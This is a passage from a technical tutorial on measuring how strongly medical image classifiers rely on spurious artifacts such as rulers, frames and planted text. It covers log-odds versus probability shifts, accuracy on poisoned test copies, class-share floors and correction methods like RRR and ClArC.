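Probabilities cannot pass 0 or 1, so the same change in log-odds moves them less near either end. A rise of 2 in log-odds takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 38 percentage points, but takes 0.98 only to 0.997, a gain of less than 2 points. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit in a language model can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

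The mean shift in probability therefore depends on the test images' starting probabilities. If a classifier gives benign images a probability of malignancy near 0, the shift will be small even if the artifact adds a lot to the log-odds. Malignant images that the classifier already scores at 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. As with flip rates, longer training can lower the mean shift in probability even if the artifact's effect on the log-odds stays the same.

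Saturation can also change how important one effect appears relative to others. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured the effects of the same interventions on the language model GPT-2 XL in both probability and logit difference. The paper computed a ratio for how strongly the effects concentrate at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of a sentence's subject. The ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With a second way of corrupting the input, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

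Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, but rounding can limit the values a computer can recover from probabilities. In the common 32-bit number format, a probability corresponding to log-odds above about 17 rounds to exactly 1, and the log-odds calculated back from it are infinite. Computing log-odds directly from the logits is safer. This is impossible for a commercial classifier that reports only a rounded score, and a score of 1.00 both with and without the artifact may hide a large difference in log-odds.

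### Choosing between probability and log-odds

The probability is the better measure when something outside the model depends on it. If a clinic tells patients their estimated risk, a change from 3% to 8% matters because patients and doctors will act on those numbers. If the probabilities are calibrated, their sum over a set of images is the expected number of malignant lesions. A mean shift of 0.05 over 1,000 images would then add 50 to that number, even though the lesions are the same.

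Log-odds can make a negligible change in probability look large. A move in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the log-odds by 2.3, as much as a move from 0.24 to 0.76, but would rarely change anyone's treatment. A few images with extreme scores can also dominate the mean. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour, reports a probability difference alongside the logits, partly because the difference always lies between −1 and 1 and so is easier to compare across inputs.

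Log-odds are better than probabilities for comparing the artifact's effect across inputs. A neural network's last layer normally computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features found by earlier layers. If one feature responds to rulers, it adds roughly the same amount to the logit whatever the lesion looks like. The amount can vary because earlier layers can combine the ruler with other features of the image. Heimersheim and Nanda argue on similar grounds that a component of a language model can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not to a probability.

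A shift in log-odds can also be read as an amount of evidence. By Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence that is independent of the rest within each class adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to the log-odds. If rulers appear with 60% of malignant lesions and 6% of benign ones in the training data, the likelihood ratio is 10, so a ruler adds log(10), or about 2.3. Rulers are missing from 40% of malignant lesions and 94% of benign ones, so the absence of a ruler adds log(0.40/0.94), or about −0.9. The paired gap is the difference between these two values, so a well-calibrated model that had learned exactly this association, and treated the ruler as independent evidence, would shift by about 3.2. A measured shift of 0.3 would then suggest that the model had learned only a little of the association.

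### Signed and absolute means

Opposite shifts cancel in a signed mean. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) added several kinds of frame, hair and ruler to skin images and counted which predictions switched. When adding a thin frame switched a prediction, the change was usually from malignant to benign. With large frames, it was usually from benign to malignant. Suppose half the images in a test receive a thin frame, which lowers their log-odds of malignancy by 1.5, and half receive a large one, which raises them by 1.5. The signed mean is 0, although every image's log-odds shifted by 1.5.

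The mean absolute shift drops the signs:

$$\overline{|\Delta \ell|} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ell_a(x_1^{(i)}) - \ell_a(x_0^{(i)})\right|$$

For the frames, it gives 1.5. It requires both outputs for each input, whereas the signed mean equals the average output on copies with the artifact minus the average on copies without it.

The mean absolute shift can overstate an artifact's effect. Any change to an image slightly disturbs a neural network's output, so the mean absolute shift stays above 0 even if the model ignores the artifact. If these disturbances are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, the mean absolute shift will be about 0.4, however many images one tests. The signed mean will approach 0 as the number of images grows, and with 400 pairs it will usually lie within 0.05 of 0.

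Editing an image can itself greatly change a model's predictions. *Evaluating the Clinical Impact of Generative Inpainting on Bone Age Estimation* (2025) used an image generator to remove artifacts from 200 hand X-rays, producing three cleaned versions of each. A model that estimates age from the bones did much worse on the cleaned images, with a mean absolute error of 30 months. A second model, which predicts sex, gave conflicting answers across the three versions for 29.5% of the patients. A mean absolute shift computed from these pairs would be large whether or not either model relied on the artifacts. The signed mean would also be unreliable, because the generator made the bones look more mature, which pushes the age estimate in one direction.

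Any edit to an image can disturb a classifier's prediction, so an artifact's effect should be compared with that of an irrelevant edit. Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020), in *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, added a black frame, a ruler or a red circle to 884 pictures of skin lesions. Frames and rulers occur in the usual collections of such pictures, but red circles do not. They reported the average change in the classifier's score, in percentage points, separately for benign and malignant lesions.

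| Added feature | Average change, benign | Average change, malignant | Largest change in either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 32.04 | 30.77 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | 1.23 | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Red circle | 1.50 | 2.27 | 15.51 |

The frame's effect is about fifteen to twenty times the circle's, so most of it must come from something specific to frames. The ruler's average effects are no larger than the circle's, so there is no reason to think from them that the classifier had learned anything about rulers in general, although predictions for a few images changed by as much as 22 points.

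The same shift in probability can correspond to very different shifts in log-odds. A rise of 32 points needs a gain of at least 1.3 in log-odds, which is the gain when the score goes from 0.34 to 0.66, but going from 0.01 to 0.33 takes a gain of 3.9. Mikołajczyk and colleagues do not say whether they averaged signed or absolute differences. The choice probably matters little for the frame, which they describe as pushing predictions towards malignant, but it could matter a good deal for the ruler, which changed some predictions from malignant to benign.

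The signed and absolute means can be reported together without extra measurements, since both are computed from the same gaps. If they are nearly equal in size, the artifact shifts almost every input in the same direction. If the absolute mean is much larger, the shifts run in both directions, and further analysis is needed to tell whether this is noise or different images responding in opposite ways.

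### The sensitivity score

The score $S$ of Anders and colleagues, which averages the norm (the length) of $f(h(x)) - f(x)$ over artifact-free inputs, is a version of the mean absolute shift for outputs with several numbers. They also define a counterpart for removal, over the set $X^{+}$ of inputs that already contain the artifact:

$$S_b = \frac{1}{|X^{+}|}\sum_{x \in X^{+}} \lVert f(h_b(x)) - f(x) \rVert$$

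Here $h_b$ removes the artifact. Anders and colleagues expect inserting an artifact to be easier than removing one. An opaque watermark destroys the pixels under it, so $h_b$ must estimate them, and any error adds to $S_b$. The advantage of removal is that it uses artifacts that really occurred. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) tests medical classifiers by removing pacemakers, chest drains and rulers, on the grounds that removing a possible shortcut is often more useful in medicine than adding one.

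The norm of a logit change measures its size but not its direction. In the three-class skin classifier, with logits ordered melanoma, mole, keratosis, changes of $(2,0,0)$, $(-2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$ all have norm 2, although the first favours melanoma, the second disfavours it and the third favours keratosis. A change of $(2,2,2)$ has a norm of about 3.5, the largest of the four, but leaves every probability unchanged.

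Subtracting the average of the three logits from each of them before computing the norm solves the last problem, because it turns $(2,2,2)$ into $(0,0,0)$. Using probabilities for $f$ also solves it but brings back saturation. The direction is harder to recover. One can average the change vectors first and take the norm afterwards:

$$S_{\text{common}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(h(x_i)) - f(x_i)\right] \right\rVert$$

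The norm of the average vector can never exceed $S$. If the two are nearly equal, the artifact shifts the model's output in much the same direction for every input, and the average vector shows which class gains. If the norm is close to 0 while $S$ is not, the artifact changes the outputs but in no common direction.

$S$ is most useful for a first search, when no one knows which class the artifact accompanied in training. Once the attacked class is known, the signed shift in that class's log-odds is more informative.

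### Comparing two models

A mean logit shift of 1.5 in one model and 0.6 in another does not show that the first relies more on the artifact, because the models' logits may be on different scales. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that different language models often have different absolute logit scales. If one model's log-odds are always 2.5 times another's, its shifts are also 2.5 times as large, even though both models make the same decisions at a probability threshold of 0.5.

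The same problem arises when comparing one model before and after a correction. Suppose a developer retrains a classifier to ignore rulers, and the mean shift falls from 1.5 to 0.6. If the retraining also shrank all the log-odds to 40% of their original size, the model relies on rulers as much as before.

A common fix is to divide the mean shift by the standard deviation of the log-odds on the artifact-absent copies. In this example, both the shift and the standard deviation shrink to 40% of their original values, so the ratio stays the same, which shows that the correction achieved nothing. The ratio also measures the artifact's effect relative to the model's ordinary variation between images.

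But the spread depends on the test set. Suppose a classifier's log-odds average −3 on benign images and +3 on malignant ones, with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each class. If half the test images are benign and half malignant, the overall standard deviation is about 3.4, so a shift of 1.5 is 0.45 standard deviations. On benign images alone, the same shift is 1.0 standard deviation. Comparing the rescaled shifts of two models therefore requires the same test images. Even then, the spread depends on how well each model separates the classes. If a correction makes a model worse at using real symptoms, the spread shrinks, and the rescaled shift can rise even though the ruler adds no more to the log-odds than before.

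Some researchers divide the shift by the size of the original output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) measures the fraction by which an intervention reduces a language model's logit difference, and prefers this to counting flipped predictions. Dividing removes the scale, but for a classifier the fraction becomes unstable on images whose log-odds start near 0, because even a small shift is large relative to the starting value.

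*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) shows why the choice of comparison matters. It used an image generator to vary clinical signs, which are real evidence and not artifacts, in pictures given to six melanoma classifiers. Strengthening the pigmentation raised the melanoma logit by 2.77 on average, with individual classifiers between 1.90 and 4.16. Strengthening signs of regression, where part of a lesion has faded, raised it by 2.17. These increases may not be due to the signs alone, because changing only the colour of the generated images also moved the logit, by 0.84 to 2.49 on average.

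The paper therefore also computed a standardised margin, which is the effect of the sign under test minus the largest effect of any other sign, divided by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits on real images. It checked the margin on positive controls, which are classifiers that should respond to a given sign, and on null classifiers, which should not. For pigment network (a mesh-like pattern in the skin) and for blood vessels, the margin separated all eight positive controls from every null classifier. For regression, the positive controls had margins near 0, so the method could not have identified a classifier that relied on regression in particular. The raw rise of 2.17 is therefore weak evidence on any scale.

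Temperature calibration adjusts for the scale of a model's logits by dividing them all by a single number $T$, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the true labels of held-out images as well as possible. If one model's logits are all 2.5 times as large as another's, its best $T$ is also 2.5 times as large, so the two models' calibrated shifts are equal.

A single number cannot correct log-odds that are too extreme at one end and about right at the other. Calibration also depends on the held-out images. If rulers accompany melanomas in those images too, the confidence of a model that relies on rulers will match its accuracy there, and calibration will not correct the shift. The same model will be overconfident again at a hospital that photographs every lesion with a ruler. Calibrating on images in which the artifact is equally common in every class avoids this, provided the developer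 already knows which artifact to balance.

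## Accuracy on poisoned copies of the test set

A more familiar way to measure an artifact's effect is to compare a classifier's accuracy on the clean test set with its accuracy on a poisoned copy, made by inserting the artifact into every image without changing the true labels. This needs no logits or probabilities, so it also works for a classifier that reports only a diagnosis. Its main weakness is that the result depends on how common the attacked class is in the test set. With some mixes of classes, a model can rely heavily on an artifact and lose no accuracy.

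### The protocol

Researchers often plant the artifact themselves, because they then know which class it accompanied. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose the attacked class and insert the artifact into a share of its training images, for example 10% of the melanomas. Keep the labels correct.
2. Train the classifier in the usual way.
3. Measure its accuracy on test images without the artifact.
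4. Insert the artifact into every test image, whatever its class, and measure the accuracy again with the same true labels.

The poisoned copy includes the images of the attacked class, which the attack success rate excludes, and correct predictions on them count toward accuracy.

Training data already contain natural artifacts, so only the last two steps remain, but researchers must take the artifact from real images. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) located band-aids automatically in photographs of skin lesions, cut them out and pasted them into the test images.

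### What a change in accuracy counts

Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the model classifies $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The change in accuracy over $n$ pairs is

$$\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c(x_1^{(i)}) - c(x_0^{(i)})\right]$$

Each term in the sum is +1 if the artifact turns a wrong prediction into a correct one, −1 if it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. Therefore

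$$\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_0 = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}\to\text{correct}} - n_{\text{correct}\to\text{wrong}}}{n}$$

Only discordant pairs, in which the model is right on one copy and wrong on the other, affect the difference in accuracy. A pair the model gets right only on the clean copy cancels a pair it gets right only on the poisoned copy.

In the example with 1,000 skin images, adding the ruler makes 122 correct predictions wrong (120 benign and 2 malignant) and 34 wrong predictions correct (4 benign and 30 malignant). Accuracy falls by (122 − 34)/1,000, or 8.8 percentage points, from 87% to 78.2%. The gross flip rate is 15.6%, so the drop in accuracy is little more than half the share of decisions that changed.

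The fall in accuracy cannot exceed the gross flip rate, because every correct prediction that becomes wrong is a flip. A published fall of 60 percentage points therefore means that at least 60% of the predictions changed. The flip rate can be larger than the fall in accuracy, because a change from one wrong class to another is also a flip but leaves accuracy unchanged.

In the example, adding the ruler lowers accuracy on benign images from 90% to 75.5% and raises accuracy on malignant images from 75% to 89%. Malignant is the attacked class, so the ruler pushes predictions for malignant images towards the right answer. The model hasn't become better at recognising melanoma, since the ruler pushes predictions for benign images towards a false alarm equally strongly.

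Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, so every class counts equally. It is a common remedy for unequal class sizes, but it can hide the effect of an artifact. In the example, the ruler changes 156 of the classifier's 1,000 decisions, while balanced accuracy falls only from 82.5% to 82.25%, because the gain on malignant images almost exactly offsets the loss on benign ones.

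The same offset can occur with other numbers. If the ruler adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every image's log-odds, classifying the poisoned copy at a threshold $\tau$ gives the same decisions as classifying the clean images at the lower threshold $\tau - \Delta$. Lowering the threshold catches more melanomas but also raises more false alarms, and balanced accuracy often changes little over a fairly wide range of thresholds.

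The AUC is even less useful, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking of the images. It did fall in the X-ray audit by Xing and colleagues, but there some images gained the view that the model associated with disease and others lost it, whereas here every image gains the artifact.

### Copies with the artifact in only one class

Researchers sometimes insert the artifact into only part of the test set. If they add it only to the attacked class, the artifact agrees with the label, as it did in training, and the copy is congruent. If they add it only to the other classes, the artifact points to the wrong answer and the copy is incongruent. The same skin classifier gives very different results on the different copies:

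| Test set | Benign accuracy | Malignant accuracy | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| Ruler in every image | 75.5% | 89.0% | 78.2% | 82.25% |
| Ruler in malignant images only | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Ruler in benign images only | 75.5% | 75.0% | 75.4% | 75.25% |

Reliance on the ruler raises accuracy above its clean-image level on the congruent copy and lowers both overall and balanced accuracy on the incongruent copy. Comparing these two copies avoids the cancellation of gains and losses that affects the fully poisoned copy. With two classes, the difference in overall accuracy between them, here 89.8 − 75.4 = 14.4 points, equals the net change in the number of malignant predictions as a percentage of the test set, because each newly detected melanoma and each new false alarm adds one malignant prediction.

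Papers use words such as "biased" or "attacked" for different kinds of test sets, so readers need to check which images received the artifact before comparing two results.

Some biased test sets contain real photographs that already show the artifact, instead of copies with the artifact added. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, trained models to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blonde hair. Shirt collars and blonde hair rarely appear together in these photographs, so a model can use a collar as evidence against blonde hair. ResNet-18, a common image network, was 96.8% accurate on the clean test set and 58.3% accurate on test photographs that show a collar. This large gap suggests that the model relies strongly on collars, but the comparison isn't paired. People wearing collars differ from the others in sex, clothing and hair, so some of them may be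 harder to classify for other reasons.

### The floor

If a model relies on the artifact so strongly that it assigns every image in the poisoned copy to the attacked class, it classifies only that class's images correctly. Its accuracy then equals the attacked class's share of the test set, which is 20% in the skin example because 200 of the 1,000 images are malignant. Accuracy can fall below this floor only if the edit also makes the model misclassify images of the attacked class.

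Such a model has a balanced accuracy of $1/K$ for $K$ classes, because it scores 100% on one class and 0% on the rest. That is 50% with two classes and 12.5% with eight, regardless of class sizes.

The floor is one consequence of a more general dependence on class shares. Let $\pi$ be the attacked class's share of the test set, $g$ the gain in accuracy on that class and $d$ the loss in accuracy on all the other images. Then

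$$\text{Acc}_1 - \text{Acc}_0 = \pi g - (1-\pi)d$$

In the example, $g$ is 14 points and $d$ is 14.5 points, so the change is 0.2 × 14 − 0.8 × 14.5 = −8.8 points. On a test set that is 80% malignant, perhaps from a clinic that sees only suspicious lesions, the same classifier would have an accuracy of 78% on the clean images and 86.3% on the poisoned copy. The ruler's influence on each image is the same as before, but accuracy now rises by 8.3 points. At a malignant share of about 51%, accuracy would not change.

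A fall from 87% to 25% is therefore close to the largest possible if the attacked class makes up a fifth of the images, but with a thousand equally common classes accuracy could fall much further. One way to allow for this is to divide the fall by the largest possible fall, which is the clean accuracy minus the floor. In the skin example this gives 8.8/67, or 13%.

For Anders and colleagues' handwritten digits, the floor is about 10% if the ten digits are roughly equally common, so the five models that dropped below 30% on the coloured copy were not far above it.

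### Text on skin lesions

*Reveal to Revise* tests several ways to remove the influence of a very strong artifact. Pahde and colleagues used ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. They inserted a short text, with random size, position and rotation, into 10% of the training images of melanoma, the attacked class. They then trained three types of image network and scored them on a held-out tenth of the collection, first in its original form and then with the text in every image.

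After training, they fine-tuned the last layers of each network for ten more passes through the training data, either normally or with one of four correction methods. RRR ("Right for the Right Reasons") penalises the model if its output is sensitive to the pixels under the artifact. CDEP penalises a different measure of that region's importance.

Anders and colleagues proposed the other two methods, which act on the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute from an image. A-ClArC adds the artifact's typical activation pattern to images during further training, so that the pattern is no longer specific to one class. P-ClArC needs no further training and removes the pattern when the model makes a prediction. The table gives accuracy on the original test set, then on the poisoned copy.

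| Fine-tuning | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.9% → 19.1% | 89.5% → 35.6% | 90.8% → 30.2% |
| RRR | 85.4% → 32.4% | 84.8% → 75.7% | 89.8% → 65.9% |
| CDEP | 86.9% → 18.9% | 87.9% → 59.4% | not applied |
| P-ClArC | 85.4% → 19.1% | 89.1% → 34.4% | 90.5% → 29.8% |
| A-ClArC | 88.9% → 21.0% | 88.9% → 45.3% | 87.3% → 79.4% |

Adding the text lowered the accuracy of the three uncorrected models by 54 to 68 points, although only a tenth of the melanomas in training had contained it. The VGG-16 was probably at or very near its lowest possible accuracy. Pahde and colleagues do not give melanoma's share of the test set, but a model that still calls every melanoma a melanoma when the text is present cannot have an accuracy below that share. The lowest accuracy in the table, 18.9%, therefore suggests that melanomas make up no more than about 19% of the test set.

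RRR reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy loss from about 54 points to 9, but lowered its accuracy on the original images by 4.7 points. No method helped the VGG-16 much. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the text's signal in that network, which had too little other information to use when only the last layer could change.

They also report the F1 score, which fell from 79.0% to 7.7% for the VGG-16. For one class, F1 combines the share of that class's images that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. If they averaged F1 over the eight classes, and 18% of the images are melanomas, a model that always answered "melanoma" would score about 4%, because its F1 would be 0.31 for melanoma and 0 for the other seven classes. The same model's accuracy would be 18%, so an averaged F1 score should not be compared directly with accuracy.

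Artifacts that occurred naturally had a much smaller effect. Pasting band-aids into every test image lowered the accuracy of the three normally fine-tuned models by 5 to 9 points. Band-aids appear with benign moles in this collection, so they push predictions away from melanoma, which is the more dangerous direction for a patient. Overall accuracy does not show which way the errors go. If moles make up half the test set, a model could miss every melanoma with a band-aid beside it and still score 50%.

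In hand X-rays for estimating children's bone age, the natural artifact was the "L" that radiologists place in the image to mark the left side. The images are scaled so that all hands look about the same size, so the letter appears larger beside a small child's hand. Adding these markers lowered accuracy by between 4.5 and 16.4 points. There is no single attacked class, because a large "L" suggests a young child and a small one an older child. A marker cut from a random X-ray can therefore shift the estimate in either direction, and some of these shifts will have cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

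Accuracy on a poisoned copy can also give a different result from heatmaps. After A-ClArC, the EfficientNet's accuracy on images with the text rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of the heatmap that fell on the text rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that A-ClArC encourages the model to reach its answer in other ways but does not directly penalise attention to the artifact. Accuracy is the better guide to the harm the text causes because it is calculated from the model's predictions.

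### Accuracy and false alarms in four medical datasets

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, repeated this type of experiment on a wider range of data. They planted a different artifact in each of four datasets:

- a black circle like the edge of a microscope's field of view, in 20% of the melanomas in ISIC 2019;
- a timestamp, in 10% of the images with disease in HyperKvasir, a collection of pictures from inside the digestive tract;
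- extra brightness, in 10% of the chest X-rays with an enlarged heart in CheXpert;
- a constant high signal in the first second of one of the twelve channels, in 50% of the heart recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy (a thickened main pumping chamber) in PTB-XL.

Besides accuracy, they report the false positive rate for the attacked class, which is the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to it. On the poisoned copy, this rate is the attack success rate. They also report the false positive rate on the clean test set, as a baseline for the attack success rate.

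| Data | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | False positives, clean | False positives, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Skin lesions | ViT | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Digestive tract | VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Digestive tract | ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
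| Digestive tract | ViT | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays | VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Heart recordings | XResNet1d50 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The skin-lesion rows also give a lower limit for the melanoma share. The ResNet50 called 85% of the other lesions melanoma, so it classified at most 15% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy was 28%, so at least about 15% of the test images must have been melanomas. With the upper limit from the text experiment, this puts the floor for ISIC 2019 between roughly 15% and 19%, if the two random test sets have similar proportions of melanomas.

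The chest X-ray ViT's accuracy of 25% is also near its floor. The model classified 97% of normal-sized hearts as enlarged, so nearly all of its correct predictions must be for hearts that really were enlarged. The skin-lesion ViT had a similar accuracy of 27% but a false positive rate of 85%, so the artifact determined the chest X-ray model's predictions more completely.

The heart recordings show most clearly why it is a mistake to rely on accuracy. The planted signal made the model report hypertrophy in 43% of the recordings without hypertrophy, up from almost none, but accuracy fell by only two points.

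Accuracy fell by only about two points, almost certainly because it averages 23 yes-or-no decisions for each recording, one for each condition. Raising the error rate by 43 points on one of those decisions lowers the average accuracy by about 43/23, or 1.9 points, which matches the reported fall. If each recording had a single diagnosis, errors in 43% of the recordings without hypertrophy would have lowered accuracy by far more than two points, unless nearly every recording showed hypertrophy.

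The same dilution makes it hard to judge a correction by accuracy. P-ClArC lowered the false positive rate on the poisoned recordings from 0.43 to 0.02, but accuracy rose only from 0.94 to 0.96. RRR lowered the false positive rate only to 0.32, which still leaves almost a third of these patients with a false finding, yet its accuracy was 0.95, nearly the same as P-ClArC's.

### Accuracy after a correction

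Researchers who test a correction usually want higher accuracy on the poisoned copy and little loss of accuracy on the clean images. The gap between the two accuracies is not enough to judge a correction, because one that ruins the model can also close the gap.

Dreyer and colleagues provide a good example. They hid a text message in the least significant bits of the pixel values of some melanoma photographs, a change that people can hardly see. They then compared several corrections, including their own, RR-ClArC. It is related to RRR, but penalises the model if its output is sensitive to the pattern of activations that represents the artifact, instead of to particular pixels. For EfficientNet-B0 the accuracies were:

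| Correction | Clean | Poisoned | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 62.9% | 21.3 |
| RRR | 83.1% | 68.7% | 14.4 |
| A-ClArC | 77.7% | 72.8% | 4.9 |
| P-ClArC | 19.7% | 29.6% | −9.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.7% | 75.6% | 3.1 |

After P-ClArC, the model was more accurate with the hidden message than without it, but its accuracy was too low to be useful on either. RR-ClArC is the most accurate on the poisoned copy but loses 5.5 points on clean images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the artifact will appear where the model is used. RR-ClArC gains 12.7 points on images with the artifact, so it breaks even if about 30% of the images contain it, assuming the artifact is equally common in every class.

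Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy on clean images because a network may represent an artifact together with useful features, so suppressing the artifact also suppresses part of the real evidence. They saw this in ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, after adding a timestamp to pictures of tench, a kind of fish. A-ClArC and P-ClArC, which cannot target a single class, made VGG-16 significantly worse at recognising classes such as "digital clock", for which digits are legitimate evidence. Overall clean accuracy fell by only 1.0 point with A-ClArC and 0.4 points with P-ClArC, since the affected classes are a small part of the thousand.

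*Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the correction only under certain conditions, for example when a detector finds the artifact in the image. The 2025 experiments included such a version of P-ClArC for the VGG16 trained on skin lesions with the black circle. The ordinary version lowered the clean accuracy from 0.85 to 0.42, while the conditional version kept it at 0.84. On the poisoned copy, the ordinary version scored 0.58 and the conditional version 0.59. Similar scores are expected there because every image contains the artifact and should trigger the correction.

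A correction can also appear to harm the attacked class if the "clean" test set is really the original one, with the artifact still in some images. Suppose 60% of the malignant test images contain a ruler. The invented skin classifier gets 89% of malignant images right with a ruler and 75% without one, so its accuracy on this class would be about 83%. If a correction made it ignore rulers and changed nothing else, its accuracy would fall to about 75%, even though it would be no worse at judging lesions. Removing the artifact from the test images, or using only images without it, prevents this misreading.

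*Reveal to Revise* calls its unaltered test set "original". On this set, the VGG-16 trained with the planted text scored 86.9%, and the one trained without it scored 80.1%. If a tenth of the melanomas in the set also contained the text, that would explain at most about 2 points of the difference. Something else must have differed between the two training runs, so small changes in the original accuracy are hard to interpret.

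### When the artifact covers real evidence

If the artifact hides genuine evidence, accuracy on the poisoned copy can fall even when the classifier doesn't rely on the artifact. Pahde and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that this limits the comparison between the poisoned and original test sets. Bareeva and colleagues show a simple case with computer-generated birds. The green box they add to the picture covers much of one bird's beak, so the two copies differ in how much of the beak is visible as well as in whether the box is there.

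Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct one VGG-16 for skin markings, band-aids and rulers in turn. The share of the heatmap on rulers fell from 24.2% to 8.5%, but the accuracy with a ruler pasted into every image rose only from 68.7% to 71.8%, still 8 points below the original accuracy of 79.9%. The model may still rely on rulers, or the pasted rulers may cover parts of the lesions, and these accuracies aren't enough to tell which.

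Artifacts differ greatly in how much of the original image they destroy. Dreyer and colleagues tested VGG-16 on images with a message hidden in the last three bits of the pixel values, which changes each value by at most 7 on a scale from 0 to 255. That cannot hide a lesion's colour or outline, so the fall in accuracy from 76.2% to 34.9% must be almost entirely a reaction to the message. They brightened bone-age X-rays by replacing each value $v$ with $0.7v + 76.5$, which turns black into grey and removes 30% of the contrast. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 49.8%, but some of this loss might have occurred even in a model that had never learned to associate brightness with age.

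To measure that part, researchers can train a reference model of the same type on data without the planted artifact and score it on the same clean and poisoned images. If its accuracy falls from 87% to 84% when rulers cover parts of the lesions, about 3 of the 8.8 points that the skin classifier lost were probably not caused by reliance on the artifact. The false positive rate also helps identify reliance, because a model that relies on the artifact should make most of its new errors by predicting the attacked class.

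## Differences between classes and between adding and removing

In the skin example, a ruler lowers accuracy on benign images and raises it on malignant ones, so pooling the two classes mixes a loss with a gain. Pooling can also hide whether researchers added the artifact or removed it. Splitting the pairs by true class and by direction of edit avoids both problems.

### The table

Each cell of the table holds the average change that the edit causes in the score of the attacked class, which is the output after the edit minus the output before it. When researchers add the artifact, this is the paired gap. When they remove it, the original image is $x_1$ and the edited one is $x_0$, so the change is the paired gap with its sign reversed. If the model relies on the artifact, the cells should look like this:

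| True class | Artifact added | Artifact removed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Score rises: false alarms that the artifact would cause | Score falls: false alarms that the artifact did cause |
| Malignant (attacked) | Score rises, often very little: melanomas found only with the artifact's help | Score falls: melanomas found only with the artifact's help |

Researchers cannot always measure the effects of both adding and removing an artifact for every class. If no benign image in the collection contains a ruler, they cannot measure the effect of removing rulers from benign images.

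The attacked class often shows almost no change when researchers add the artifact, because a good classifier already gets most of that class's images right. In the skin example, only 50 of the 200 malignant images could switch to a malignant prediction, compared with 720 of the 800 benign images. The change may also be small because some natural images already contain the artifact. If 60% of the malignant photographs have a ruler, inserting one into all of them gives most of them a second ruler, which may not affect the predictions. The test should therefore start from images without the artifact.

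Removal is usually the more informative edit for the attacked class. If the ruler had been in all 200 malignant images from the start, the classifier would have recognised 178 of them, and removing the ruler would have changed 30 of those 178 predictions (17%) to benign. Adding the ruler to these same 30 images looked like an improvement.

### Saturation or interaction

A small probability gap in the attacked class can have two causes, and log-odds can distinguish them. In both these invented models, adding a ruler raises the log-odds of malignancy by 2 for the benign image. The models differ only in their predictions for the malignant image.

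| Model | Image | Log-odds, $x_0$ → $x_1$ | Gap in log-odds | Probability, $x_0$ → $x_1$ | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Benign | −1 → 1 | +2 | 0.27 → 0.73 | +0.46 |
| C | Malignant | 3 → 5 | +2 | 0.95 → 0.99 | +0.04 |
| D | Benign | −1 → 1 | +2 | 0.27 → 0.73 | +0.46 |
| D | Malignant | 3 → 3.3 | +0.3 | 0.95 → 0.96 | +0.01 |

The two models look nearly the same when measured in probability. Model C gives the ruler the same weight in both images, and its probability gaps are unequal only because of saturation. Model D gives the ruler less weight when the lesion looks malignant.

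A simple formula covers both cases. Let $e$ be the evidence from the lesion, with −1 for the benign image and +1 for the malignant one, and let $r$ be 1 if a ruler is present and 0 if not. Then

$$\ell = 1 + 2e + w r + v\,e r$$

and the paired gap is $w + ve$. In model C, $w = 2$ and $v = 0$, so the gap does not depend on the lesion. In model D, $w = 1.15$ and $v = -0.85$, which gives 2 for the benign image and 0.3 for the malignant one. The term with $v$ is the interaction between the artifact and the class evidence. A negative $v$ means the ruler matters most when the lesion looks harmless. A positive one means the classifier gives rulers more weight when the lesion already looks suspicious.

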